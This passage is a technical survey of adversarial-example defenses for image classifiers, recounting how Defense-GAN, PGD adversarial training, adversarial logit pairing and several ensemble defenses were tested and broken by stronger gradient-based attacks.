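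Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, is the one defense they broke only partly. It uses a generator G, a network trained to turn random numbers z into images that look like the training data. To classify an image x, the defense uses gradient descent to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z). Samangouei and colleagues had attacked it by computing gradients through the whole search. Even with no limit on distortion, that attack fooled their weakest model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%, which is another sign that the gradients were misleading.

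Reparameterization avoids the search altogether. Let g be the step that causes the trouble. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \text{ for all } z$$

Then f(g(h(z))) is the same as f(h(z)), and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients and never touch g. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator. If the search always found the nearest image that G can produce, it would return such an image unchanged. The attack has three steps:

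1. Find the z for which G(z) is closest to the original image.
2. Starting there, adjust z by gradient descent to minimize the distance to the original plus a term that is low when the classifier is wrong:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

3. Submit G(z) as the adversarial example.

With 50,000 iterations, which took less than a minute per image, the attack fooled the classifier every time. The average distortion was 1.46 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the images the generator can produce, which contradicts the assumption behind the defense.

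The examples nevertheless failed against Defense-GAN as implemented, because its search often returns a slightly different image even when G can produce the given image exactly. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy to 55%.

Even that result is a weaker break than the table suggests. Athalye and colleagues' bound of 0.005 on MNIST is the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, judging by their conversion of 1.45 to 0.0019. The largest changes therefore had an L2 size of about 4, slightly above Carlini and Wagner's threshold of 3.81 for noticeable changes. Errors in Defense-GAN's search protected it more than its theory did, and such accidental protection is unreliable. But Athalye and colleagues had not shown how to get past it, and in their talk they named Defense-GAN as a challenge for others.

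### The two without obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully reduce the claimed robustness of two defenses, adversarial training with PGD, by Mądry and colleagues, and cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues. Cascade adversarial training resembles ensemble adversarial training because it also uses adversarial examples from another network. The trainer computes iterative adversarial examples on a first network, adds them to the training set, and trains a second network on the enlarged set, using only single-step attacks during that training. An added loss term keeps the logits for a clean image and its adversarial version close.

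Na and colleagues tested their cascade-trained network with a strong iterative attack and reported 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, and they report that Mądry and colleagues' method reaches more than 70% at the same bound. Because Na and colleagues tested soundly, their published accuracy under attack was lower than that of several of the seven defenses that turned out to have no robustness at all.

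Athalye and colleagues cleared Mądry and colleagues' defense because iterative attacks on it succeed some of the time, as they should, and because its designers had run all the tests for signs of obfuscated gradients. In an earlier version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues wrote that every defense they knew of that masks gradients shows at least one of these signs. In the later version, they say only that the signs may not cover every case. Other researchers still treated the tests as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense which adds random noise to a network can pass all five tests even when most of its apparent robustness comes from obfuscated gradients. The better evidence for the two surviving defenses is that Athalye and colleagues, who had just broken six others, attacked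 both with almost no success.

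## Mądry's networks and adversarial logit pairing under the same attack

Athalye and colleagues could hardly lower the accuracy of networks adversarially trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues had already invited other researchers to attack their networks, publishing their code and later the weights. In almost four years, the best attack on their MNIST network lowered its white-box accuracy by less than two percentage points. In March 2018, three researchers at Google Brain added a loss term to the same kind of training and reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, where adversarial training alone had reached 3.9%. By July, another team had reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6%. Both defenses had passed tests with PGD, but the two teams had used it very differently.

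### Training and first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After ordinary training it had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. They then trained the same design only on adversarial examples, using 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 from a random start. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network, with ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of size 2/255.

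According to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), each training update with N attack steps takes N + 1 forward and backward passes, which is 8 for the CIFAR-10 network and 41 for the MNIST network. Training against PGD also takes a large network. The smallest MNIST networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after training against PGD they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Adversarial training lowered the wide network's accuracy on clean images by about eight percentage points.

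Mądry and colleagues then tested the networks with stronger attacks than they had used in training. On MNIST, 40 steps from one start left 93.2% accuracy, 100 steps left 91.8%, and 100 steps from each of 20 random starts left 89.3%. They claimed the lowest figure. On CIFAR-10, they increased the number of steps from 7 to 20 and found that other settings made little further difference.

### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

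In June 2017, the month they posted the paper, Mądry and colleagues opened a contest, with rules set out in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Attackers got the training code, the architecture and a public network, but had to fool a second network whose weights were kept secret. The organizers published a cryptographic hash of the secret file so that they could not swap it unnoticed. Each attacker submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organizers checked the limit, ran the secret network on the images and reported its accuracy. In July they added a second contest, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), with a limit of 8/255.

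They released the secret weights in October and December 2017 and then began to rank white-box attacks. The MNIST contest accepted entries until May 2022. The last row of the table gives the position at the end of August 2018.

| Network | Lowest accuracy in the paper | Organizers' best attack in the contest | Best attack listed | Fall from the paper's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, weights secret | 95.4% | 96.08% | 92.76% (September 25, 2017) | 2.6 points |
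| MNIST, weights released | 89.3% | 89.62% | 88.00% (August 30, 2021) | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, weights secret | 64.2% | 63.39% | 63.39% (July 12, 2017) | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, weights released | 45.8% | 47.04% | 44.71% (August 21, 2018) | 1.1 points |

The contest networks scored a little higher than the paper's under similar white-box attacks, so they probably came from different training runs. On the contest networks alone, the drops are 3.3, 1.6, 0 and 2.3 points.

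Most of the progress on the white-box MNIST list came from the organizers. One run of 100-step PGD left 92.52% accuracy, and 50 random starts lowered that by 2.9 points to 89.62%. Over almost four years, twelve entries from other people lowered it by another 1.6 points to 88.00%, a difference of 162 digits out of 10,000. One of the twelve, Square Attack (88.25%, January 2020), uses no gradients. If the network's gradients had been misleading PGD, an attack that ignores them should have found many more errors.

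Transfer attacks on MNIST did somewhat better. A week after the first entries, Florian Tramèr reduced accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. In September, AdvGAN, a network trained to produce adversarial examples, reduced it to 92.76%. The CIFAR-10 list has no black-box entry from an outsider, so the organizers' own attack remained the strongest. That attack used the adversarially trained public network as its source. With the same one-step attack, examples from that network reduced accuracy to 67.25%, while examples from an ordinary network reduced it only to 85.23%.

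All of these scores are upper bounds. The organizers ranked each set of images separately, and someone who picked the most harmful version of each digit from all the sets could probably get a score below 88%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Athalye and colleagues endorsed this kind of training but noted that nobody had shown it to work on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, training a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images for about six days on 53 GPUs. The network's white-box accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training.

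They then added a penalty for giving a clean image and its adversarial version different logits. Adversarial training teaches a network to answer "cat" for both, but it gives the network no sign that the changed picture resembles this particular cat. For a batch 𝕄 of m clean images x and their adversarial versions x̃, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimizes

$$J(\mathbb{M},\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|f(x^{(i)};\theta) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\big\|_2^2$$

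where J is the usual cost of adversarial training, f gives the logits and λ sets the weight of the penalty, mostly between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a network gives a picture logits of 9 for "cat" and 6 for "truck", and gives the adversarial version 7 and 6.5. It answers "cat" both times, but the penalty is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. Training can lower the penalty by making the network treat the two pictures more alike, as intended. It can also shrink all the logits. Dividing these four by ten reduces the penalty to 0.0425 and changes neither answer.

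ALP raised white-box accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% to 96.4%. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained with it had 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255. Kannan and colleagues took the lowest accuracy over eight attacks, but each attack aimed at one particular wrong label. Four of the attacks took only one gradient step, and the other four took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each. Ten such steps cover 20/255, while the permitted range for each value is 32/255 wide, so an attack that starts near one edge can't reach the other. Mądry and colleagues' 20 steps on CIFAR-10 could cross their narrower range more than twice.

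Kannan and colleagues also tried two variants that take less computation because they omit adversarial training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. To their surprise, both seemed to work. A network trained with logit squeezing and random noise scored 86.4% on MNIST under white-box PGD. They took this as a reason to study the variants further, but it was also a reason to doubt the attack, because it is hard to see why giving a three and a seven similar logits should make a network robust.

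One result in Kannan and colleagues' paper does not depend on whether ALP works as a defense. Adversarial examples computed on an ALP network lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues suggested that the examples transferred well because the ALP network had been trained on multi-step attacks. This explanation fits the results of the CIFAR-10 contest.

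### The released ImageNet network

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained networks in July 2018. That month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the released test on the ImageNet network, and accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. They then ran their own implementation of standard PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With random target labels and ε = 16/255, the network returned the attacker's label 98.6% of the time and the correct one 0.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. A network with ordinary training did about as badly at this ε.

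To find out why the extra steps mattered, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a surface around individual test images. They changed each image in two directions, one given by the sign of the gradient and the other by a random pattern of +1 and −1. Around some images, the ALP network's surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and its loss was lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps on such a surface but still found adversarial examples.

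Engstrom and colleagues also found two differences between ALP and the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues had set out to solve. ALP includes the loss on clean images, whereas the min-max problem counts only the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. ALP also trains on targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for testing on ImageNet, and Kannan and colleagues had followed that advice in training too. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the advice did not apply to training, and that a defense that stops only targeted attacks is weaker.

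In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the numbers in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks. The first was an Inception v3. The second was a 50-layer ResNet for images of 64 × 64 pixels, according to the page for the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*. Their training probably differed too. The released network learned its labels from clean images and used adversarial images only in the penalty, while the paper mainly recommends learning labels from both. The 0.6% result therefore refutes the claim for the released network. The original 27.9% remains unverified, though a test limited to ten steps gives little reason to believe it.

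### Later tests with more restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues filled part of this gap in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They trained their own networks with and without logit pairing, searched for the PGD settings that lowered accuracy the most, and restarted the attack many times. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, with random target labels and ε = 16/255.

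| Training | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP network released by Kannan and colleagues | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| ALP, labels learned from clean images | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only adversarial images | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only adversarial images, with ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

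Under a ten-step attack, the released network looked best by a wide margin, but under the strongest attack it came second to last. Training only on adversarial images worked best against that attack. Adding ALP to this training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points (two images) and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points.

ALP did better on CIFAR-10. At the same ε of 16/255, a network that used adversarial images only in the ALP penalty kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the better of two networks that used adversarial training alone. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 88.9% and 88.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful on 1,000 images. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that ALP may add a little robustness, but far less than its designers claimed. They could not rule out that even this gain came from a distorted loss surface.

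The cheap variants failed completely. On MNIST, logit squeezing fell from 70.6% under default PGD to 5.0% with larger steps, more of them and 10,000 random starts, and clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. (These were Mosbach and colleagues' own copies, since Kannan and colleagues had released no such networks.)

So many starts were necessary because, for some digits, only a few of them led to an error. If one start in 1,000 works, a single start has a 0.1% chance of finding an adversarial example, 100 starts have about a 10% chance, and 10,000 starts are almost certain to find one. Mądry and colleagues had not seen this on their own networks, where 100,000 starts ended at very similar losses. Mosbach and colleagues put their networks online in the repository *evaluating logit pairing methods* and asked other researchers to find attacks that need less computation.

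### Why one claim held up

The most important difference is that Mądry and colleagues ran their test attack, PGD, until the loss leveled off, while Kannan and colleagues stopped after ten steps. Kannan and colleagues relied on the earlier paper's suggestion that PGD is a "universal" attack, so that a network which resists it should resist any attack that uses gradients. But the evidence for this came from those fuller runs, on networks with smoother loss surfaces than the one Kannan and colleagues tested.

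PGD with default settings can overstate the robustness of even a sound defense. Mosbach and colleagues' copy of Mądry's MNIST defense scored 95.2% under the default attack and 88.0% under their strongest attack, a difference of about 7 points. For logit squeezing, the difference was about 66 points. From the default scores alone, a tester could tell that logit squeezing was the weaker defense, but not that it gave no useful protection.

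On Tiny ImageNet, ALP networks that learned their labels only from clean images had 0.8% accuracy under the strongest attack. Accuracy rose to 13.5% when half of the images were adversarial and to 16.5% when all were. On CIFAR-10, however, the ALP networks that learned their labels from clean images or from a mixture did better than the one that learned them only from adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues also confirmed Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that training on untargeted attacks works better than training on targeted ones.

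Early exposure to outside attackers is a large part of the reason to believe that Mądry's networks are robust. Attackers could work on the MNIST network from the month the paper appeared. ALP's designers published their claim in March but did not release their networks until July, and the claim was refuted that same month. They deserve some credit for releasing the networks at all, and Engstrom and colleagues thank them for it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the organizers' report on a later contest, compares the situation to cryptography, since most attacks on a model fail for trivial reasons such as gradient masking.

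### Larger bounds, other norms and other changes

Mądry's robustness claim held up, but it covers only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. More than half of the CIFAR-10 test images still have an adversarial example within that limit. On ImageNet, with a limit twice as large as on CIFAR-10, similar training by Kannan and colleagues reached only 3.9% accuracy under attack.

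On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply as soon as ε goes much above 0.3. Mądry and colleagues looked inside the network and found a likely reason. Its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those has a single nonzero weight, so the layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\, \alpha x - \beta)$$

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. This is a threshold. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a dark pixel of 0.1 can rise by 0.3 to 0.4 and the output stays at zero. If the attacker may add 0.45, the pixel reaches 0.55 and the change gets through. Training seems to have tuned the thresholds to the bound it used. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy declines more smoothly, a larger bound brings no such sudden collapse.

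The thresholds also cause gradient masking under the L2 norm. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so PGD cannot detect that a large change to it would matter. PGD failed to find adversarial examples on the MNIST network even at an L2 distance of 4.5, which is enough to turn some digits into others. No classifier can be that robust, so the network fails a standard check for masking under L2, although it passed every test under another norm. Mądry and colleagues reported the problem themselves. They ran an attack that uses only the network's predictions and found the network much less robust under L2 than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

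Other kinds of change fall outside both norms. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* includes rotated pictures and inputs found by simple guessing among its examples. MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for CIFAR-10 defenses, uses nine types of attack, including elastic distortions and color shifts, at 20 strengths each. It ranks networks on their average and worst results.

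## Three ensembles attacked in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defense, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they tested whether these better-tested defenses were robust. They attacked thirteen and got past all of them using only well-known techniques.

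Three of the thirteen defenses are prediction ensembles. Ensemble Diversity trains its members to differ in their predictions for the wrong labels, a second defense uses error-correcting codes from telecommunications, and EMPIR combines the votes of networks with different numerical precision. All three were presented as robust to white-box attacks without adversarial training. The attacks reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, under 5% and 1.5%, respectively.

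Each of the thirteen papers had passed independent review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, Tramèr and colleagues kept only one. The ensembles fit this rule loosely. The team say they chose a second ensemble because the first had not been robust, and a third because its low-precision networks were a different approach. They report every defense they selected, including those with less tidy results, but a failure rate for defenses in general can't be estimated from thirteen hand-picked ones.

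The ensembles were also among the less carefully tested of the thirteen defenses. Their designers relied on standard attacks, so their failure is weaker evidence about adaptive testing than the failure of defenses whose designers had built attacks tailored to them.

### Recurring themes and consistent losses

Earlier attack papers mostly showed only the final, successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues also describe their guesses and failed attempts, and they draw one general rule and six narrower themes. The rule is to keep attacks simple, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. The table illustrates the themes with others of the thirteen defenses.

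| Theme | Defense | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense | Mixup Inference | Computed gradients through its random mixing of images | Accuracy from about 57% to 43.9% |
| Target the parts that matter | Generative classifiers | Attacked one of the four terms in each class score | Accuracy below 5% |
| Pick an easier objective | Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Aimed directly at the point that represents each wrong class | Accuracy from 24% to under 0.5% |
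| Use a consistent loss | The Odds are Odd | Copied the logits of a clean image from another class | Detection from 71.4% to 0% |
| Suit the search to the loss | k-Winners-Take-All | Averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes | Accuracy from 13.1% to 0% |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | The same | Accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% |

The attack on Mixup Inference left accuracy at 43.9% rather than near zero. However, the defense is applied to an adversarially trained network that has 42.5% accuracy without it, so it added almost nothing.

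A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. PGD searches for an image with a high loss, so if the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimizer can end up at an image that fails to fool the defense. The Odds are Odd proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it if the predicted label's lead over another label shrinks too much. Ordinary PGD makes the wrong label's lead as large as it can. Noise can shrink an abnormally large lead by a lot, so a higher loss made the image easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the image the same logits as an ordinary picture of something else. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of their examples.

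### Ensemble Diversity

Because adversarial examples transfer most easily between similar networks, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together with a reward for being different and averaged their predicted probabilities. Rewarding the networks for making different mistakes on clean images would have reduced accuracy, so they let all the networks agree on the right label and rewarded disagreement about the other labels.

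Take an image with the true label y. Remove y's probability from each member's output and scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

The diversity is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if two coincide. Suppose two members classify an image of a dog, and the only wrong labels are "cat" and "frog". If one member assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If one assigns all its wrong-label probability to "cat" and the other to "frog", the diversity is 1.

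For K members with outputs F¹ to F^K and average output 𝓕, training minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{CE}(F^k, y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\mathcal{F}) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of each member. H is the entropy of the average output, which is large when the probabilities are spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term cannot work without the entropy term, because every member would then ideally give the true label a probability of 1, leaving no probability on the wrong labels to diversify. Their main setting was α = 2 and β = 0.5, with three 20-layer ResNets. By their formula for the ideal solution, each network would give the true label a probability of only about 59% and spread the other 41% over its own three wrong labels.

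The ensemble had 93.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for three normally trained networks. Most of that gain did not need the diversity term, since accuracy was 43.2% with the entropy term alone. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term also makes the members more diverse, so the two effects are hard to separate. But the entropy term also lowers confidence, which makes it similar to logit squeezing, whose apparent robustness vanished under stronger attacks.

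Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the objective that should mask gradients, but they found oddities in the results. Pang and colleagues had run many attacks, but three of them (PGD, PGD without a random start, and the momentum attack from the 2017 competition) are so similar that if one fails, the others probably fail too. On CIFAR-10, PGD often did worse with a random start than without one. At ε = 0.02, the diverse ensemble was ahead of an adversarially trained one without the random start, at 31.0% against 27.8%, but behind with it, at 30.4% against 32.8%. The comparison in which the diverse ensemble seemed to win by 30.4% to 27.8% mixed these two attacks. A lead under any of these attacks was still surprising for a defense that had never trained on adversarial examples.

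The number and size of the steps probably explain the first oddity. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the edge of the permitted region from the original image. From a random start, the attack can run out of steps before it reaches the far edge, as in the test of adversarial logit pairing.

Tramèr and colleagues took the released ensemble and its own test code and strengthened the attack bit by bit, at ε = 0.01:

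| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published test, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| The boundary attack, repeated | 0% |

The largest drop, 22 points, took no extra computation. The perturbation bound is also small, about 2.6/255, which is less than a third of the usual bound for CIFAR-10.

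Testers can learn the most from the row at 10%, where running PGD for more than 250 steps changed nothing. PGD had converged, so a tester who only checked for convergence would have stopped there and reported 10% for an ensemble that has no robustness at this bound. PGD starts close to the original image and moves outward. The boundary attack, which Brendel, another of the four, had developed with other researchers, starts well outside the bound from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, and moves toward the original along the border between right and wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with 20 PGD steps at fifteen times the permitted bound, then took 20 steps back along the border.

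### Error-correcting codes

A message sent over a noisy line can be recovered despite some errors if the permitted messages differ from one another in many positions. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) applied this idea to the labels of a classifier. An ordinary network has one output per class, and the target for "cat" is a 1 in the cat position and 0 everywhere else, so any two targets differ in only two positions. Verma and Swami instead gave each class a codeword of, for example, 32 entries, each +1 or −1. Each position divides the ten classes into two groups, and a network learns to predict which group an input belongs to.

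In their 32-entry code, any two codewords differ in 16 positions. If an attacker flips seven answers, the output is seven positions away from the right codeword and at least nine from every other, so the nearest codeword is still the right one. With raw outputs z and an S-shaped function σ that squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1, the probability of class k is

$$p(k) = \frac{\max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_k,\, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\sigma(z)\cdot C_i,\, 0)}$$

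where C_k is the codeword for class k. The product σ(z)·C_k is large if the outputs agree with the codeword.

The code helps only if the answers don't all fail together, so Verma and Swami divided the questions among four separate networks, with eight questions each for the 32-entry code. (Tramèr and colleagues simplify this to one classifier per question.) Verma and Swami acknowledge in a footnote that the analogy with a noisy line is imperfect, because an attacker chooses the change instead of making it at random.

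On CIFAR-10, the 32-entry ensemble had 57.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's adversarially trained network in the same test. The ensemble had about one seventeenth as many parameters and needed no adversarial training. The published NeurIPS review of the paper (2019) called the results "very promising".

Verma and Swami denied that gradient masking explained their results. They plotted accuracy on MNIST against ε and argued that its rapid fall toward zero showed genuine robustness. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing. Verma and Swami also reported that the 32-entry ensemble kept 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is another warning sign because that attack normally has no limit on the size of its perturbations.

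The likely cause was in the code. After computing the class probabilities, the program took their logarithms and passed these to a softmax. On paper, the two operations cancel, since the probabilities already sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log p)_k = \frac{e^{\log p(k)}}{\sum_i e^{\log p(i)}} = p(k)$$

The cross-entropy loss in the attack then takes another logarithm. This sequence of calculations is numerically unstable. The formula for p(k) can return exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Rounding can also erase the gradient of the squeezing function σ. If σ is the hyperbolic tangent and a raw output is 10, the result differs from 1 by about four billionths. 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1 and computes a slope of zero, so PGD gets no gradient information from that output.

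Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack. These changes brought accuracy below 20% at ε = 0.031.

They then added three routine improvements. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels, ran each targeted attack from five random starts (45 runs per image), and kept any adversarial example found during the 100 steps instead of checking only the last step. Accuracy fell below 5%, which moved the ensemble from ten points above Mądry's network to about forty points below it.

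### EMPIR and the majority vote

A network normally stores its weights and the outputs of its neurons as 32-bit numbers. With only k bits, each number has to take one of 2^k values, and for a neuron's output a between 0 and 1 the rounding is

$$\mathrm{quantize}_k(a) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,a\big)}{2^k-1}$$

With two bits, an output can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so 0.40 and 0.45 both become 1/3. Earlier studies had found that low-precision networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones but make more mistakes on clean images. In *EMPIR*, Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) tried to get both robustness and accuracy on clean images by combining one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and choosing the class by majority vote, where the class with the most votes wins. Because low-precision arithmetic takes so little computation, the two extra networks increase the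 total by less than 25%.

Sen and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, rose 15.2 points, from 11.6% to 26.8%. More than half of that gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, under which accuracy was 48.5%. Under PGD, accuracy was 13.55%, compared with 10.69% for a single undefended network. An attacker would choose PGD, so the claim should have been a gain of about three points.

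The EMPIR paper also reported that EMPIR beat adversarial training with PGD, which scored only 8.5%. But the adversarially trained network was trained with ε = 0.3, almost ten times the bound that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so its low score doesn't show what adversarial training can do at a sensible bound.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but Sen and colleagues' code already replaced it with a usable approximation in the backward pass, much as BPDA does. Their attack may have been weak because of how it combined the three networks. At each step, it averaged the gradients of only the networks that had voted for the winning class. Once the attack fooled one network, it left that network's gradient out of the average, so later steps didn't account for that network and may have undone its error.

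Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest alternative. They averaged the probabilities from all three networks,

$$\hat f(x)_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(f_1(x)_i + f_2(x)_i + f_3(x)_i\big)$$

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of this average. They knew that the loss was not consistent. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker wants the second one, the target. These are the probabilities that the three networks give to the target for two altered images:

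| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Votes for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.34 | 2 of 3 |
| Image B | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1 of 3 |

Image A fools the ensemble and image B does not, although B's average target probability is almost twice as high. An optimizer that maximizes this average and could reach either image would therefore end at B, and the attack would fail. With three networks and two classes, the target class can win the vote at any average above 1/3, but it is certain to win only when the average exceeds 2/3.

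The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Sen and colleagues had measured 13.55% at ε = 0.1, which permits more than three times as much change, so accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5% either.

Tramèr and colleagues were surprised by the result and offer no detailed explanation. The most likely explanation is that none of the three networks was robust. PGD can usually push an undefended network to a confident wrong answer, and the same changes tend to work on networks with the same architecture and training data. If all three give the target 90%, the average is far above 2/3 and agrees with the vote. The loss fails only in close cases, and this ensemble produced few of them. If each network were somewhat robust, the same loss could make the ensemble look more robust than it is.

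A softened vote comes closer to consistency. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, divide each network's logits by a small temperature τ before the softmax, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1:

$$\text{soft vote}(z) = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

The attack used τ = 0.1. If two networks give the target 0.6 and the third gives it 0, the plain average is 0.40 and the softened average is about 0.66. If the probabilities are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.60 and the softened average is about 0.34. The softened average therefore correctly ranks the first case above the second. It would still rank images A and B in the wrong order, because 0.51 becomes only about 0.60. A lower temperature would fix that but would also bring the slope close to zero over more of the range.

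### Whether diversity can help in principle

The linear classifier that illustrated Goodfellow and colleagues' argument gives a partial answer. Its weights had an average size of 0.01, and an attacker could shift its score by 0.96. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of three such classifiers, whose weights all have size 0.01 but independent signs. For a quarter of the pixel values, all three weights have the same sign, so their average is also 0.01 in size. For the rest, two weights cancel and the average is a third of that size. Overall, the average size falls to 0.005 and the possible shift to 0.48. With five classifiers, the possible shift is about 0.36. An attacker could therefore change the classification of an image with an average score of 0.4 when there are one or three classifiers, but not when there are five.

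A majority vote of three classifiers does no better here than an average. The attacker can ignore one classifier and fool the other two, which agree in sign on half of the pixel values. Changing those values shifts both scores by 0.48, which is enough to change how both classify an image that each scores at 0.4.

Diversity can therefore help if the members reach the right answer in unrelated ways, but it is doubtful that they do. They learn from the same pictures, and whatever reliably separates cats from trucks will show up in all of their weights. Averaging doesn't cancel this shared part, and an attacker can use it against every member at once. The average of several linear classifiers is also itself a linear classifier, so a single one with the averaged weights would be just as robust. An ensemble of deep networks doesn't reduce to a single network in this way, but its members face the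 same conflict between being accurate and being different from each other.

Diversity also makes an ensemble's adversarial examples harder to find, but not rarer. Yu and colleagues describe how the members' effects on the loss can cancel. If raising one pixel value increases one member's loss by 3 and lowers the losses of two others by 2 and 1, the sum is zero and an attack on the whole ensemble gets no direction from that pixel. However, the attacker may not need to fool every member. Suppose an ensemble adds up the logits of eight networks. If seven prefer the right label by 1 and the eighth prefers a wrong one by 10, the wrong label wins by 3. Yu and colleagues found that their attack often succeeded against such ensembles while most members still gave the right answer. Low transfer between members, which Pang and colleagues had measured and offered as support, is therefore weak evidence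 about whether any image fools the ensemble.

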